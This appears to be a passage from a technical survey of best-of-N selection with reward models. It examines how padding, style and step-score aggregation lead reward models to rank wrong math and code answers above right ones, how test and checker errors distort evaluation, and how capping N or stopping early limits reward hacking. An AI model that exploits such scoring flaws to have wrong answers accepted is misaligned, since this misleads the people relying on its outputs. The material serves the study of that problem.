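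A pool of answers can be too small to show a decline. In the simulations with Student's t errors and 30 degrees of freedom, the quality of the chosen answer kept rising up to N = 512, the largest size tested. In theory, it must eventually fall back to the average, because even these errors have heavy tails.

The proof by Dorner and colleagues discussed earlier shows that extrapolating from small N is no safer. They also saw the problem when they used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B to rate Qwen3-1.7B's answers on the whole GSM8K test set. Accuracy was the same with both raters when there were few samples, but a clear gap appeared with more.

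The distribution of scores gives some evidence about larger N. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong answers that score above each value. A line that keeps getting steeper suggests normal tails, a straight line suggests exponential tails like those of the Laplace distribution, and a line that flattens suggests heavy tails. But the plot also ends at the highest score in the pool, so it may miss rare heavy-tailed errors with higher scores.

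Faults confined to the very highest scores matter little to a system that draws only a few answers. If a reward model's only fault lies in the top 0.01% of its scores, it can lower best-of-64 accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. Enough prompts and a pool of answers somewhat larger than N are therefore sufficient to measure how well best-of-N works at that N.

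## Why a reward model scores wrong answers above right ones

Six reward models in PPE ranked Python programs so badly that their errors must have depended on whether a program was correct. Some feature of an answer, such as its style, its length or the model that wrote it, probably changes the score without changing the chance that the answer is correct. If every answer to a prompt gains the same amount, the ranking stays the same. If the gains vary but are unrelated to correctness, they add noise to the ranking. If wrong answers gain more than right ones, they can score higher.

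Researchers can show that a feature of an answer affects its score by changing only that feature. Other studies show only that reward models misrank answers more often when the feature is present, so something else could be causing the errors.

### Style, length and the order of steps

In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3-70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 math problems and insert a plausible mistake into half of the solutions. They then edited the solutions without changing the final answers, by padding them with redundant steps, reordering independent steps, or adding phrases such as "clearly". Five process reward models scored the 4,687 usable solutions before and after each edit.

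Padding raised Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's score by more than 10% on 47.6% of solutions. Reordering had the largest effect on Math-Shepherd, another process reward model, where it raised 32.8% of scores by more than 10% and cut the correlation between score and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23. Some of that drop may have come from reorderings that damaged the solution, which people found in 11.3% of the sample they checked. The researchers removed the damaged solutions they identified.

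Because these were interventions, the edits must have caused the changes in score. Their effect on ranking is less certain, because the correlation pools solutions to different problems and can fall even if the order of solutions within each problem stays the same.

The arithmetic of padding shows when the order does change. Suppose a process model scores a solution by the average of its k step scores, r̄, and someone adds m steps with an average score of r′. Shihab and colleagues show that the score changes by

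m/(k + m) × (r′ − r̄).

Suppose a wrong solution has five steps that average 0.6 and a right one has five steps that average 0.7. Padding the wrong solution with five steps that score 0.9 raises its average to 0.75, above the right one's. If both solutions get the same padding, their averages are 0.75 and 0.80, so the right one still ranks higher. Padding therefore harms the ranking when wrong solutions contain more of it than right ones.

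*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller effects of style. Tiwari and colleagues used GPT-4o to rephrase math solutions or change how wordy they were, and scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B nearly always moved by less than 0.1. Differences in measurement help reconcile this result with *EST-PRM*, which counts a rise from 0.30 to 0.34 as inflation even though it is well within 0.1. For the Qwen model, Tiwari and colleagues also scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step, so adding a step cannot raise the solution's score unless it changes the scores of later steps.

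Edits that damaged the reasoning exposed larger faults. When Tiwari and colleagues paired solutions with unrelated questions, Skywork's scores typically fell by about 0.8, but Qwen's barely moved. When they inserted false assumptions into the reasoning, many of Qwen's scores fell by the full 1.0, but many others barely changed. A corrupted solution that keeps its score is roughly tied with the correct solution it came from, so a small advantage in style would be enough to put the wrong one first. Input format can also cause misranking, as apparently happened when Tulu-3 scored MATH500 answers without the questions.

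For code, most of the evidence comes from language models asked to judge it, not from trained reward models. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) reports that longer variable names, authoritative statements and comments vouching for the code all pushed verdicts towards "correct". Even two-character names had an effect, and larger judges were not reliably more resistant. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes a stricter test in which a judge sees two identical programs, one labelled as a refined version of the other, so any preference must come from the label.

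These biases may matter less within one prompt than the experiments suggest. If a generator writes all its programs in the same style, a preference for long variable names raises every score by a similar amount. The ranking changes only if the style varies between programs, and it shifts in favour of wrong programs only if they use the preferred style more than correct ones do.

### Hard and easy problems

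A reward model may rank answers less accurately on hard problems because it may be unable to solve them itself. This is separate from the effect shown earlier, where correct answers being rarer on hard problems lowers the success rate at every score without changing the order. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports that language models recognised correct answers less often on harder problems, while their success at rejecting wrong answers had no predictable relationship with difficulty. This suggests that the models were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, since giving every answer a lower score should also have made them reject more of the wrong ones. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at judging answers too, but these findings are correlations, and better solvers differ from worse ones in many other ways.

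A model can check a solution without solving the problem itself. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to difficult math problems and compared their verdicts on each step with human judgments. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a weak test, because a model that accepted every step would judge exactly the same share correctly as it had written correctly.

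*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed comparison of easy and hard problems. It sorts MATH500 problems into five levels by how many of ten answers from Qwen2.5-3B were correct, from level 1 (at least nine) to level 5 (at most one). It then samples 128 answers per problem and compares majority voting with best-of-N, using one reward model that scores whole answers (Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B) and one that scores steps (Skywork-o1-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B).

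| Level | Problems | Majority vote | Best-of-128, whole answers | Best-of-128, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 163 | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 2 | 83 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 71.1% |
| 3 | 56 | 80.4% | 69.6% | 78.6% |
| 4 | 65 | 49.2% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| 5 (hardest) | 133 | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that reward models hurt performance on simple questions, but much of this pattern comes from the baseline, majority voting. With many samples, majority voting is nearly always right when the correct answer is the most common one and nearly always wrong otherwise. It therefore sets a very high bar on easy problems and a very low one on hard problems, whatever reward model it is compared with.

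A random pick is a better baseline for judging the ranking. On level 5, the hardest problems, at most about 10% of answers were correct, so both reward models beat a random pick. On level 1, a random pick would have been correct at least about 90% of the time. The process model's top-scored answer was correct on 88.3% of the 163 problems (95% interval about 83% to 93%), which was no better than a random pick and may have been worse. Although few level 1 answers were wrong, the process model gave a wrong answer the highest score on about 12% of the problems.

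The process model did poorly on easy problems only on some benchmarks. On the easiest GSM8K problems it scored 98.3%, compared with 99.7% for majority voting, and it was right on all 31 problems at the next level. On the easiest level of OlympiadBench, both reward models and majority voting scored 100%, so easiness alone is unlikely to be the cause. The data also cannot confirm that reward models rank answers less accurately on hard problems, although the low AUCs that Dughmi and colleagues found on HMMT suggest they do.

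### A wrong answer that the generator keeps giving

A generator often makes the same mistake many times on one problem. If the reward model scores that mistake highly, drawing more samples doesn't help, because it produces more copies of the mistake. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, 40% share one wrong answer that scores above them, and the remaining 30% are wrong and score below them. The AUC is 0.43, and best-of-N accuracy falls from 30% with one sample to under 2% with eight. The scoring error changes the ranking of answers to the same problem because it raises one group above the others.

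*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) examines 1,400 answers from Qwen2.5-3B to one MMLU-Pro math question, number 647. The reward model ArmoRM gave overlapping scores to right and wrong answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of N answers (best-of-N) raised accuracy from 30% with one sample, but accuracy stayed below 80% even for large N.

On question 647, the reward model separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly, but it doesn't systematically score a particular mistake higher. If 30% of all answers are correct and accuracy levels off just below 80% at the very highest scores, correct answers are still about nine times as likely as wrong ones to reach those scores. This overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers is compatible with monotonicity.

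A few other questions in the same study come closer to showing that the reward model favours a particular mistake. In one analysis, Rakhsha and colleagues left out questions on which a correct answer outscored a wrong one in fewer than 25% of pairs, because every selection method they tried had a success rate of zero on those questions. One repeated mistake with a high score would produce this result, but so would several different high-scoring mistakes.

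One finding suggests that a reward model does not usually favour a particular wrong answer over the correct one. Rakhsha and colleagues repeatedly ran best-of-N on small subsets of the answers and chose the final answer that won most often. On MATH500, this was 2.5 to 11.35 percentage points more accurate than ordinary best-of-N across six combinations of generator and reward model. If one wrong answer usually beat the correct one, choosing the most frequent winner would have lowered accuracy.

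Li and colleagues looked at the highest-scoring wrong answer to each question. On most questions, fewer than five samples shared its final answer, and common wrong answers rarely scored highest. But part of this pattern would appear by chance. If only four of the sampled answers to an easy question are wrong, at most four can share the highest-scoring wrong answer. A fair test would compare the frequency of the highest-scoring wrong answer with that of a wrong answer picked at random.

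### Answers unlike the training data

Li and colleagues suggest that rare wrong answers score highly because they are unlike the answer pairs the reward model was trained on. To test the effect of more varied answers, they raised the generator's sampling temperature and kept the reward model the same. As the temperature rose, the wrong answers became more varied and best-of-N accuracy fell steadily. Majority-voting accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct sample stayed stable up to a temperature of about 0.9.

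Raising the generator's temperature changed several things at once. A higher temperature can lower the share of sampled answers that are correct, which would reduce best-of-N accuracy even if the reward model ranked answers equally well. A majority vote could hide this decline as long as the correct answer remained the most common. The experiment therefore shows that temperature affects best-of-N accuracy, but not that unfamiliar answers are the reason.

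It is also hard to tell why a judge misses more errors from some generators than from others. *Variation in Verification* reports that stronger generators make errors that are harder to detect, but this may be because the errors are unlike the judge's training data or because they are more subtle. The failures in PPE also varied with the generator, but the generators' prompts were not all the same, which may explain some of the variation.

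Lee and colleagues trained four kinds of reward model on MMLU-Pro answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then used them to choose among answers from four other generators, ranging from a 3-billion-parameter model to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The generative outcome model was still the best reward model overall. To measure how much a change of generator hurts a reward model's performance, researchers would have to train one version of the same reward model on each of two generators' answers, then test both versions on both sets of answers.

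Filtering the training data can also create a mismatch. For their generative process model, Lee and colleagues kept a critique only if its verdicts on the steps agreed with the step labels. Critiques of long solutions met this condition less often, so the filter removed many long solutions. On a standard measure of the distance between two distributions, filtering increased the gap between training and test solution lengths from 0.20 to 3.08. Across the 14 subjects, the model's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller where this gap was larger (a correlation of −0.63). The correlations were weak for the other three kinds of reward model. However, subjects with long solutions may be difficult for other reasons, and the researchers did not retrain the model with the long solutions restored.

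### How process models combine step scores

A process model can score every step reasonably well and still rank solutions badly, because the ranking also depends on how the step scores are combined. Suppose four solutions to one problem have the following step scores.

| Solution | Step scores | Last step | Minimum | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, long | Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
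| Right, recovers from a mistake | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.74 |
| Wrong, short | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Wrong, early error and fluent ending | 0.9, 0.3, 0.95, 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.78 |

The last-step rule ranks the wrong solution with the fluent ending first. The product ranks the short wrong solution first, because every additional step lowers the score. The minimum and the average both rank the long correct solution first, but the solution that recovers from a mistake last.

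The right rule for combining step scores depends on what each score means. Tiwari and colleagues used the last step's score for Skywork's model, which estimates the chance of success at each point, and the minimum score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which was trained to find the first error. Dughmi and colleagues instead used the last step's score with the Qwen model. In Lee and colleagues' tests, the choice of rule made little difference.

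Solutions that recover from a mistake are common enough to matter. Lee and colleagues counted them in ProcessBench, a set of math solutions in which people marked the errors. A wrong step followed by a correct final answer occurred in 15.3% of cases. Process models judged these solutions particularly badly, and they did worse when built on a 7-billion-parameter model than on a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Outcome models improved with size. The researchers attribute the difference to training data which assumes that every step after the first error is wrong too. (Some of these solutions may have reached the correct answer by luck, which is a problem with the labels.)

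An outcome model might do well on such solutions merely by recognising the correct final answer. To test this, Lee and colleagues kept the final step but replaced the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The outcome models did much worse, so they must have been using the reasoning as well.

Errors can also build up with length. If a process model has an independent 98% chance of accepting each correct step, it accepts every step of a correct ten-step solution 82% of the time, but every step of a correct fifty-step solution only 36% of the time. A long correct solution can therefore score below a short wrong one.

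Lee and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the expected squared error in the logarithm of a process model's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. Their bound for outcome models does not depend on length. A larger error does not always change how answers rank, so they also tested the prediction on MMLU-Pro. Across subjects, the correlation between average solution length and the gain over majority voting was −0.61 for the generative process model but only −0.06 for the discriminative one. With 14 subjects, only the first correlation is clearly different from zero, and the mismatch in training lengths could explain it equally well.

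### Why process models accept wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) reports how often several models accept right and wrong steps on the PRMBench benchmark. The models include ThinkPRM and GenPRM, which are generative, Qwen-PRM and ReasonEval, which output scores directly, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model.

| Model | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | Ratio |
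|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 1.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 1.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 1.7 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 41.8% | 2.0 |

The generative models accept fewer wrong steps for every right step they accept. This may be partly because they are stricter, since raising any one model's acceptance threshold usually has the same effect.

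Agrawal and colleagues attribute the bias to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, the set of step labels that Lightman and colleagues released, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole solutions are. A model trained to predict each label separately may therefore lean towards "correct". This is plausible, but the imbalance in PRM800K cannot directly explain the results for Qwen-PRM, which was trained on the filtered automatic labels of Zhang and colleagues.

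A bias towards judging steps correct doesn't always change how a reward model ranks solutions. If the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of every step, ranking solutions by their last or lowest step score gives the same order as before, although ranking them by the product of their step scores may not. The bias causes misranking under the first two rules only if it adds more to the log-odds of wrong steps than right ones, as it would if the model gave steps higher scores for sounding plausible.

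Label errors in training are another possible cause. Lee and colleagues tested this by randomly flipping some of the PRM800K step labels before training. The discriminative process model got much worse, while the generative one was more robust. However, they measured F1 at a fixed threshold, so part of the decline could come from scores shifting without changing their order.

Accepting wrong answers limits best-of-N more than rejecting right ones does. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a reward model that only accepts or rejects whole answers. They show that accuracy approaches 100% as N grows if the model accepts no wrong answers, even if it rejects some right ones. If it accepts some wrong answers, accuracy levels off below 100%.

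But once a model accepts some wrong answers, rejecting right ones lowers the limit too. The earlier formula for a ROC curve with initial slope L gives the limit, with L now equal to the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted. When 10% of answers are correct and the model accepts 30% of the wrong ones, the limit is 27% if it accepts every right answer and 16% if it rejects half of the right answers.

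### Training that reduced the fault

Agrawal and colleagues developed PRISM, a training method that compares steps instead of labelling them separately. Each training pair contains a right and a wrong next step for the same partial solution. As in the Bradley–Terry formula, the loss depends only on the difference between the two steps' scores, so it penalises ranking them in the wrong order. PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs, which the researchers increased to about 220,000 by treating later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps. These added steps are hard negatives, wrong examples that are difficult to tell from right ones.

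The share of wrong PRMBench steps accepted fell from 69.3% to 47.1%, and best-of-N accuracy rose by up to 33%. A stricter threshold could explain the first change but not the second, because it would not change how solutions are ranked. PRISM introduced the new loss, the hard negatives and a schedule from easy pairs to hard ones together, so the results do not show how much each contributed. The hard negatives could also teach the model to mark down correct solutions that skip steps, because a later step used as a negative may be mathematically correct and only premature.

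Recent language models that judge code seem to have the opposite bias. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes a test by Mahmud (2026) in which twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one of the models missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Even a judge that missed 3.5% and rejected 59% would be about 12 times as likely to accept a correct design as a buggy one, so it would still rank correct designs higher on average. If 10% of a generator's designs were correct, best-of-N accuracy with that judge would level off at 57%, compared with 76% for a judge that had the same miss rate but rejected only 2% of the correct designs.

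## Errors in the correctness labels

The tests so far compare a reward model's scores with a checker's labels, and some of those labels are wrong. When an answer labeled wrong outscores one labeled right, one of the labels may be incorrect. Let a be the probability that the checker passes a wrong answer, and b the probability that it fails a right one.

*AetherCode* (2025) treats a problem's tests as a classifier and measures the share of correct programs that pass, which is 1 − b, and the share of incorrect programs that fail, which is 1 − a. Other studies often report the share of passing answers that are wrong or the share of failing answers that are right, and these figures also depend on the share of all answers that are right.

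### How often tests mislabel programs

A faulty program passes if no test triggers its fault. On a random sample of 300 problems, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) found that an average of 8.27% of incorrect programs passed all the original tests. Adding generated tests reduced this to 2.11%. In *OJBench* (2025), every model's score fell as the number of tests per problem grew, as one would expect if small test sets let faulty programs through.

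Even the official tests on contest sites miss faults. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, had coding agents write new tests for 106 problems from AtCoder, one of the sites that LiveCodeBench draws on. Of 20,375 human-written programs that AtCoder had accepted, one agent's tests exposed 589 as faulty (2.9%), and five agents' tests together exposed 906 (4.4%). The true number may be higher, because the new tests can miss faults too.

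Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, none of which the model o3 had solved consistently. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. The flawed problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, but b, the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, can't be calculated from that figure because it could be small on one flawed problem and close to 1 on another.

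LiveCodeBench's evaluator has also marked correct answers wrong. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) notes that it requires an exact match after little more than stripping whitespace. *GVS5H* (2026) found that 4 of 100 hard problems had several valid answers, of which the evaluator accepted only one. The evaluator also mishandled one way of reading input in Python, returning the first line again whenever the program tried to read the next. Of 5,425 outputs containing code, 371 read input this way, and the evaluator marked 86% of those wrong, compared with 18% of the others. Correcting both faults raised GPT-5.6-Terra's score from 69.8% to 80.8%. Claude Fable 5, which never reads input this way, rose only from 87.4% to 90.4%.

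Programs that exceed the time limit are harder to judge. They may still give the right output, and whether they should count as correct depends on what the problem's author intended. For this reason, Xie and colleagues left timeouts out of their count of faulty programs.

Adding tests can catch more wrong programs but also fail correct ones. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, the generated tests failed some known-correct programs on 134 of 257 problems. Ficek and colleagues report an average of 3 tests per problem for MBPP and 108.5 for its extended version, MBPP-Plus. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, cite a finding that MBPP's original tests passed 15.3% of the programs that extended tests failed. On inspection, only about half of these programs were really wrong. The six reward-model failures in PPE were all on MBPP-Plus, so some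 of the programs counted as wrong there may have been right.

### How often answer matching mislabels math

In math, answer matching rarely passes a wrong final answer but often fails a right one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, using GPT-4o's judgments as the reference. More than 99% of the answers that passed were right. But the checkers failed an average of 14% of the right answers, and up to 22% on Skywork-OR1, a harder dataset. They also failed a larger share of the right answers from stronger models.

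Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *TinyV* that, of 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had failed, 38.5% were right. This is compatible with a much lower b (the share of right answers that the checker fails), because the figure also depends on how many answers are right. If b is 14% and every wrong answer fails, right answers make up 36% of the failures when 80% of all answers are right, but only 1.5% when 10% are right.

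Correctness labels depend heavily on the checking software. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in mathematically identical forms and gave them to four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. With the default settings of Math-Verify, a widely used checker, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Real answers don't contain these variations at the same rates, so these figures don't estimate b. Another of the four checkers also accepted wrong answers. It tolerated a 0.01% error, so when the right answer was 10,000 or more, it accepted every answer that was off by one.

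A right final answer can also come from wrong reasoning. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) had people give each solution up to 7 points for covering a list of standard steps. Of 996 solutions with the right answer, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less for their reasoning. A valid but unusual method might also score badly on this scale.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions selected by best-of-N. In one, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct described the steps needed to solve a contest problem, carried out none of them, and then gave the right answer. Such false positives made up a larger share of the right answers on harder benchmarks, and selecting from more samples didn't eliminate them.

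### Errors that do not depend on the score

Suppose that, on a given prompt, a and b are the same at every score. Of the answers with score r, a fraction h(r) are right, and 1 − b of those pass. The other 1 − h(r) are wrong, and a fraction a of those pass. The observed success rate is therefore

(1 − b)·h(r) + a·(1 − h(r)) = a + (1 − a − b)·h(r).

Gupta and Joshi give the same formula for noisy rewards in reinforcement learning. If a + b is less than 1, the observed rate rises and falls exactly where h does, so the errors neither create nor remove violations of monotonicity. This holds even if a and b differ between prompts, because the argument applies to each prompt separately.

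The errors flatten the curve. If a is 0.08 and b is 0.14, a real fall of 10 percentage points looks like a fall of 7.8, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many answers. If a + b were 1, the observed curve would be flat, and if the sum were above 1, the curve would be inverted.

The AUC moves towards 0.5, by an amount that depends on the base success rate p. If p′ = a + (1 − a − b)·p is the share of answers that pass, then

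observed AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) · p(1 − p)/[p′(1 − p′)] · (true AUC − 0.5).

The table shows the observed AUC when the true AUC is 0.9.

| Base success rate | 2% of wrong answers pass | 14% of right answers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.68 |

On the hard prompt in the first row, wrong answers are so common that if 2% of them pass, two thirds of the passing answers are wrong. These label errors make a good reward model look mediocre. On the easy prompt, marking right answers as wrong has a similar effect.

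Wrong answers that pass can also bring unsolvable prompts into the test. If every answer to a prompt is wrong but each has a 0.2% chance of passing, a sample of 512 will include at least one pass 64% of the time. The prompt then counts as solvable, with an expected AUC of 0.5. Some of the low AUCs that Dughmi and colleagues found could have arisen this way.

### Errors that change with the score

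A checker's errors often depend on some feature of the answer, and the same feature may also affect the reward model's score. When it does, a and b vary with the score, and the observed success rate can fall where the true rate rises, or rise where it falls. Here are two examples with three score levels.

| Score level | Example 1, true rate | Example 1, observed | Example 2, true rate | Example 2, observed |
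|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

In the first example, the checker makes errors only at the top score level, where it fails 30% of the right answers. True accuracy never falls as the score rises, but the test shows a fall at the top level. Failing more than 17% of the right answers there would be enough to cause this. LiveCodeBench's input fault could have this effect if a reward model gave higher scores to programs that read input in the affected way.

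In the second example, the checker's only error is to pass 25% of the wrong answers at the top level, so the test shows the success rate rising there when it actually falls. As N grows, measured best-of-N accuracy would rise towards 55%, while true accuracy would tend to 40%.

This second kind of error is a particular risk when a reward model was trained on the same kind of tests that the benchmark uses. If the training tests miss a certain mistake, the model can learn to give high scores to answers that contain it. Those wrong answers will then get high scores and also be labeled correct if the benchmark's tests miss the same mistake.

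### Relabelling a sample

A tester can check whether label errors matter by relabelling some answers more carefully, starting with high-scoring failures and low-scoring passes, where errors make a good reward model look bad. The tester should also relabel random samples of high-scoring passes and low-scoring failures, ideally without seeing the scores or the original labels. Relabelling only the first two groups would bias the result, because changing high-scoring failures to "correct" can only raise the top of the curve and changing low-scoring passes to "wrong" can only lower the bottom. Every correction would make the curve look more monotone, and the tester would still miss the hidden fall in the second example.

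The corrected success rate in a score band is the pass rate times the fraction of passes that were right, plus the failure rate times the fraction of failures that were right. At the top level of the first example, 42% of answers pass and 58% fail. If relabelling confirms all the sampled passes but shows that 31 of 100 sampled failures were right, the corrected rate is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.31 = 0.60, with a margin of about 5 percentage points either way. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) uses a similar correction to estimate how often models reach right answers by invalid shortcuts, based on expert labels for 300 solutions, some flagged by an automatic auditor and some cleared by it.

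A program that passed its tests can be rechecked by searching for an input on which it fails. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a model that searches for inputs likely to separate correct programs from incorrect ones, and one such input exposed a faulty program that had passed a benchmark's tests. The new tests need checking too. Xie and colleagues took the expected output from eight accepted solutions, used brute-force programs to resolve disagreements, and confirmed that the problem's rules allowed each input. Of one agent's 729 reproducible findings, they withdrew 125 because the expected output was wrong and 15 because the difference was only rounding.

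For math, the first step is to use a checker that recognises equivalent expressions. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) recommends comparing the answers as text first and using Math-Verify's symbolic comparison only if they differ. Huang and colleagues gave the answers that still failed to a language model. This raised the share of right answers that passed by about 3 percentage points, and more than 98% of the answers that passed were still right. Using a language model to check every answer is riskier. In one test on MATH-500 that Gupta and Joshi cite, a language model passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones.

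Researchers should report the rank curve and AUCs under both the original and the corrected labels, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the checker. *GVS5H* lists each of its benchmark scores this way, as originally graded and after each correction. However, the regrading covered only programs that had failed, so the corrections could only raise the scores.

### Which definition of correctness to use for a process model

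Process reward models score the reasoning, but most math labels cover only the final answer. If a process reward model gives a low score to a correct answer with invalid reasoning, a test based on final answers counts that score against the model, even though it was trained to score invalid reasoning low.

If a system returns only the final answer, the labels should reflect only whether that answer is correct, because nothing else affects best-of-N accuracy. If the goal is to evaluate the process reward model itself, or if the solutions will be used as proofs, explanations or training data, a solution should count as correct only if its answer is right and its reasoning supports that answer.

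Requiring every step to be correct may be too strict. *Hard2Verify* uses this rule, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions passed, although more than half of the model's steps were correct. With so few correct solutions, a test on a single prompt could detect very little. The rule also rejects solutions that contain a mistake but later correct it. A more practical standard is to ignore minor errors that don't affect the final answer, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did.

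Applying it requires human readers or a language model whose judgments people have checked, because GPT-4o did poorly when Wang and colleagues tried it for this task. The hardest HMMT problems would take little work, because only a few of the 512 solutions to each problem reach the right final answer. Reading those few would show whether Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had ranked sound solutions too low or had correctly marked down solutions that were right by luck.

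## Choosing a selection rule after the check

If the labels are sound, three test results together support best-of-N for any N up to the size of the tested pool: the rank curve never clearly falls, few prompts have an AUC reliably below 0.5, and the top ranks are at least as accurate as the ranks just below them. As shown earlier, this support is weaker near that limit and absent beyond it. A system with a checker can also check answers in score order, as ADAP does.

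### Capping the number of samples

If the success rate rises over most of the ranking and falls only near the top, best-of-N can still work with a small N. The best N also roughly shows where the fall begins, because adding a sample matters most near the N/(N + 1) quantile of the ranking. When Tulu-3 scored MATH500 answers without the questions, the best N was 3. This puts the start of the fall near the 75th percentile, so the problem was not limited to the very highest-scoring answers.

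Gui and colleagues tested a cap on N across PPE's 65 combinations of reward model and benchmark, again choosing N on one half of the prompts and measuring accuracy on the other. If the four top-scoring answers on the first half were correct less often than average, they chose the best of eight values of N from 1 to 32. Otherwise they kept N = 32.

The cap raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points (95% interval 0.19 to 1.68) compared with always using N = 32. Nearly all of this gain came from the six combinations whose top four answers did worse than average, where accuracy rose by 9.2 points (5.2 to 13.8). Four of those six had a best N of 1, which means ignoring the scores. These four accounted for more than four fifths of the gain on the six, so the cap helped mainly by ignoring the scores of bad reward models.

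Softened selection did about as well. It picks at random from all 32 answers, with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the answer's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. With λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and a large λ strongly favours the top one. With λ chosen on half of the prompts, the average gain on the other half was 0.68 points (−0.03 to 1.56) across all combinations and 9.2 points on the six bad ones. This implies an average loss of about 0.2 points on the other 59. Even with the largest λ tested, the method returned the top answer only about 87% of the time, which may explain the loss.

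### Stopping early without labels

A cap needs labelled answers and applies the same N to every prompt. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* proposes a stopping rule that uses only the scores on the current prompt:

1. Draw and score at least 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
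3. If the lower distribution has the larger spread, use the earlier formula for n* to estimate when wrong answers will catch up.
4. Stop if n* is no larger than the number of answers drawn, and return the top-scoring one. Otherwise keep drawing, up to the planned N.

The rule assumes that correct answers have a higher mean score than incorrect ones. This was false for about 11% of the problem–generator pairs described earlier, but stopping could do harm only in the 1.4% that fit the delayed-improvement pattern. Requiring the two means to differ by at least one point would reduce that share to 0.4% and keep about four fifths of the pairs in which stopping should help.

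These percentages come from the true labels, so they leave out errors in the fit. The fit produces two groups even when every answer is wrong, which happens in 72% of samples of 32 if 1% of answers are correct.

The table compares early stopping with always drawing 8,192 samples. "Hacking cases" are those in which the researchers found reward hacking.

| Reward model | All cases, fixed N | All cases, early stopping | Hacking cases, fixed N | Hacking cases, early stopping | Cost saved |
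|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

Early stopping saved a fifth to a third of the compute with little change in overall accuracy, but it was much less effective at preventing reward hacking. Accuracy in the hacking cases had been 15.7% to 25.2% with only 32 samples, so the rule often stopped sampling too late or not at all.

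### Voting when some prompts rank backwards

Neither method solves the problem when the reward model ranks a prompt's answers backwards across the whole range. A system usually can't recognise such prompts without labels, so it can't apply a different rule to them. It needs one rule that does reasonably well on both these prompts and the others.

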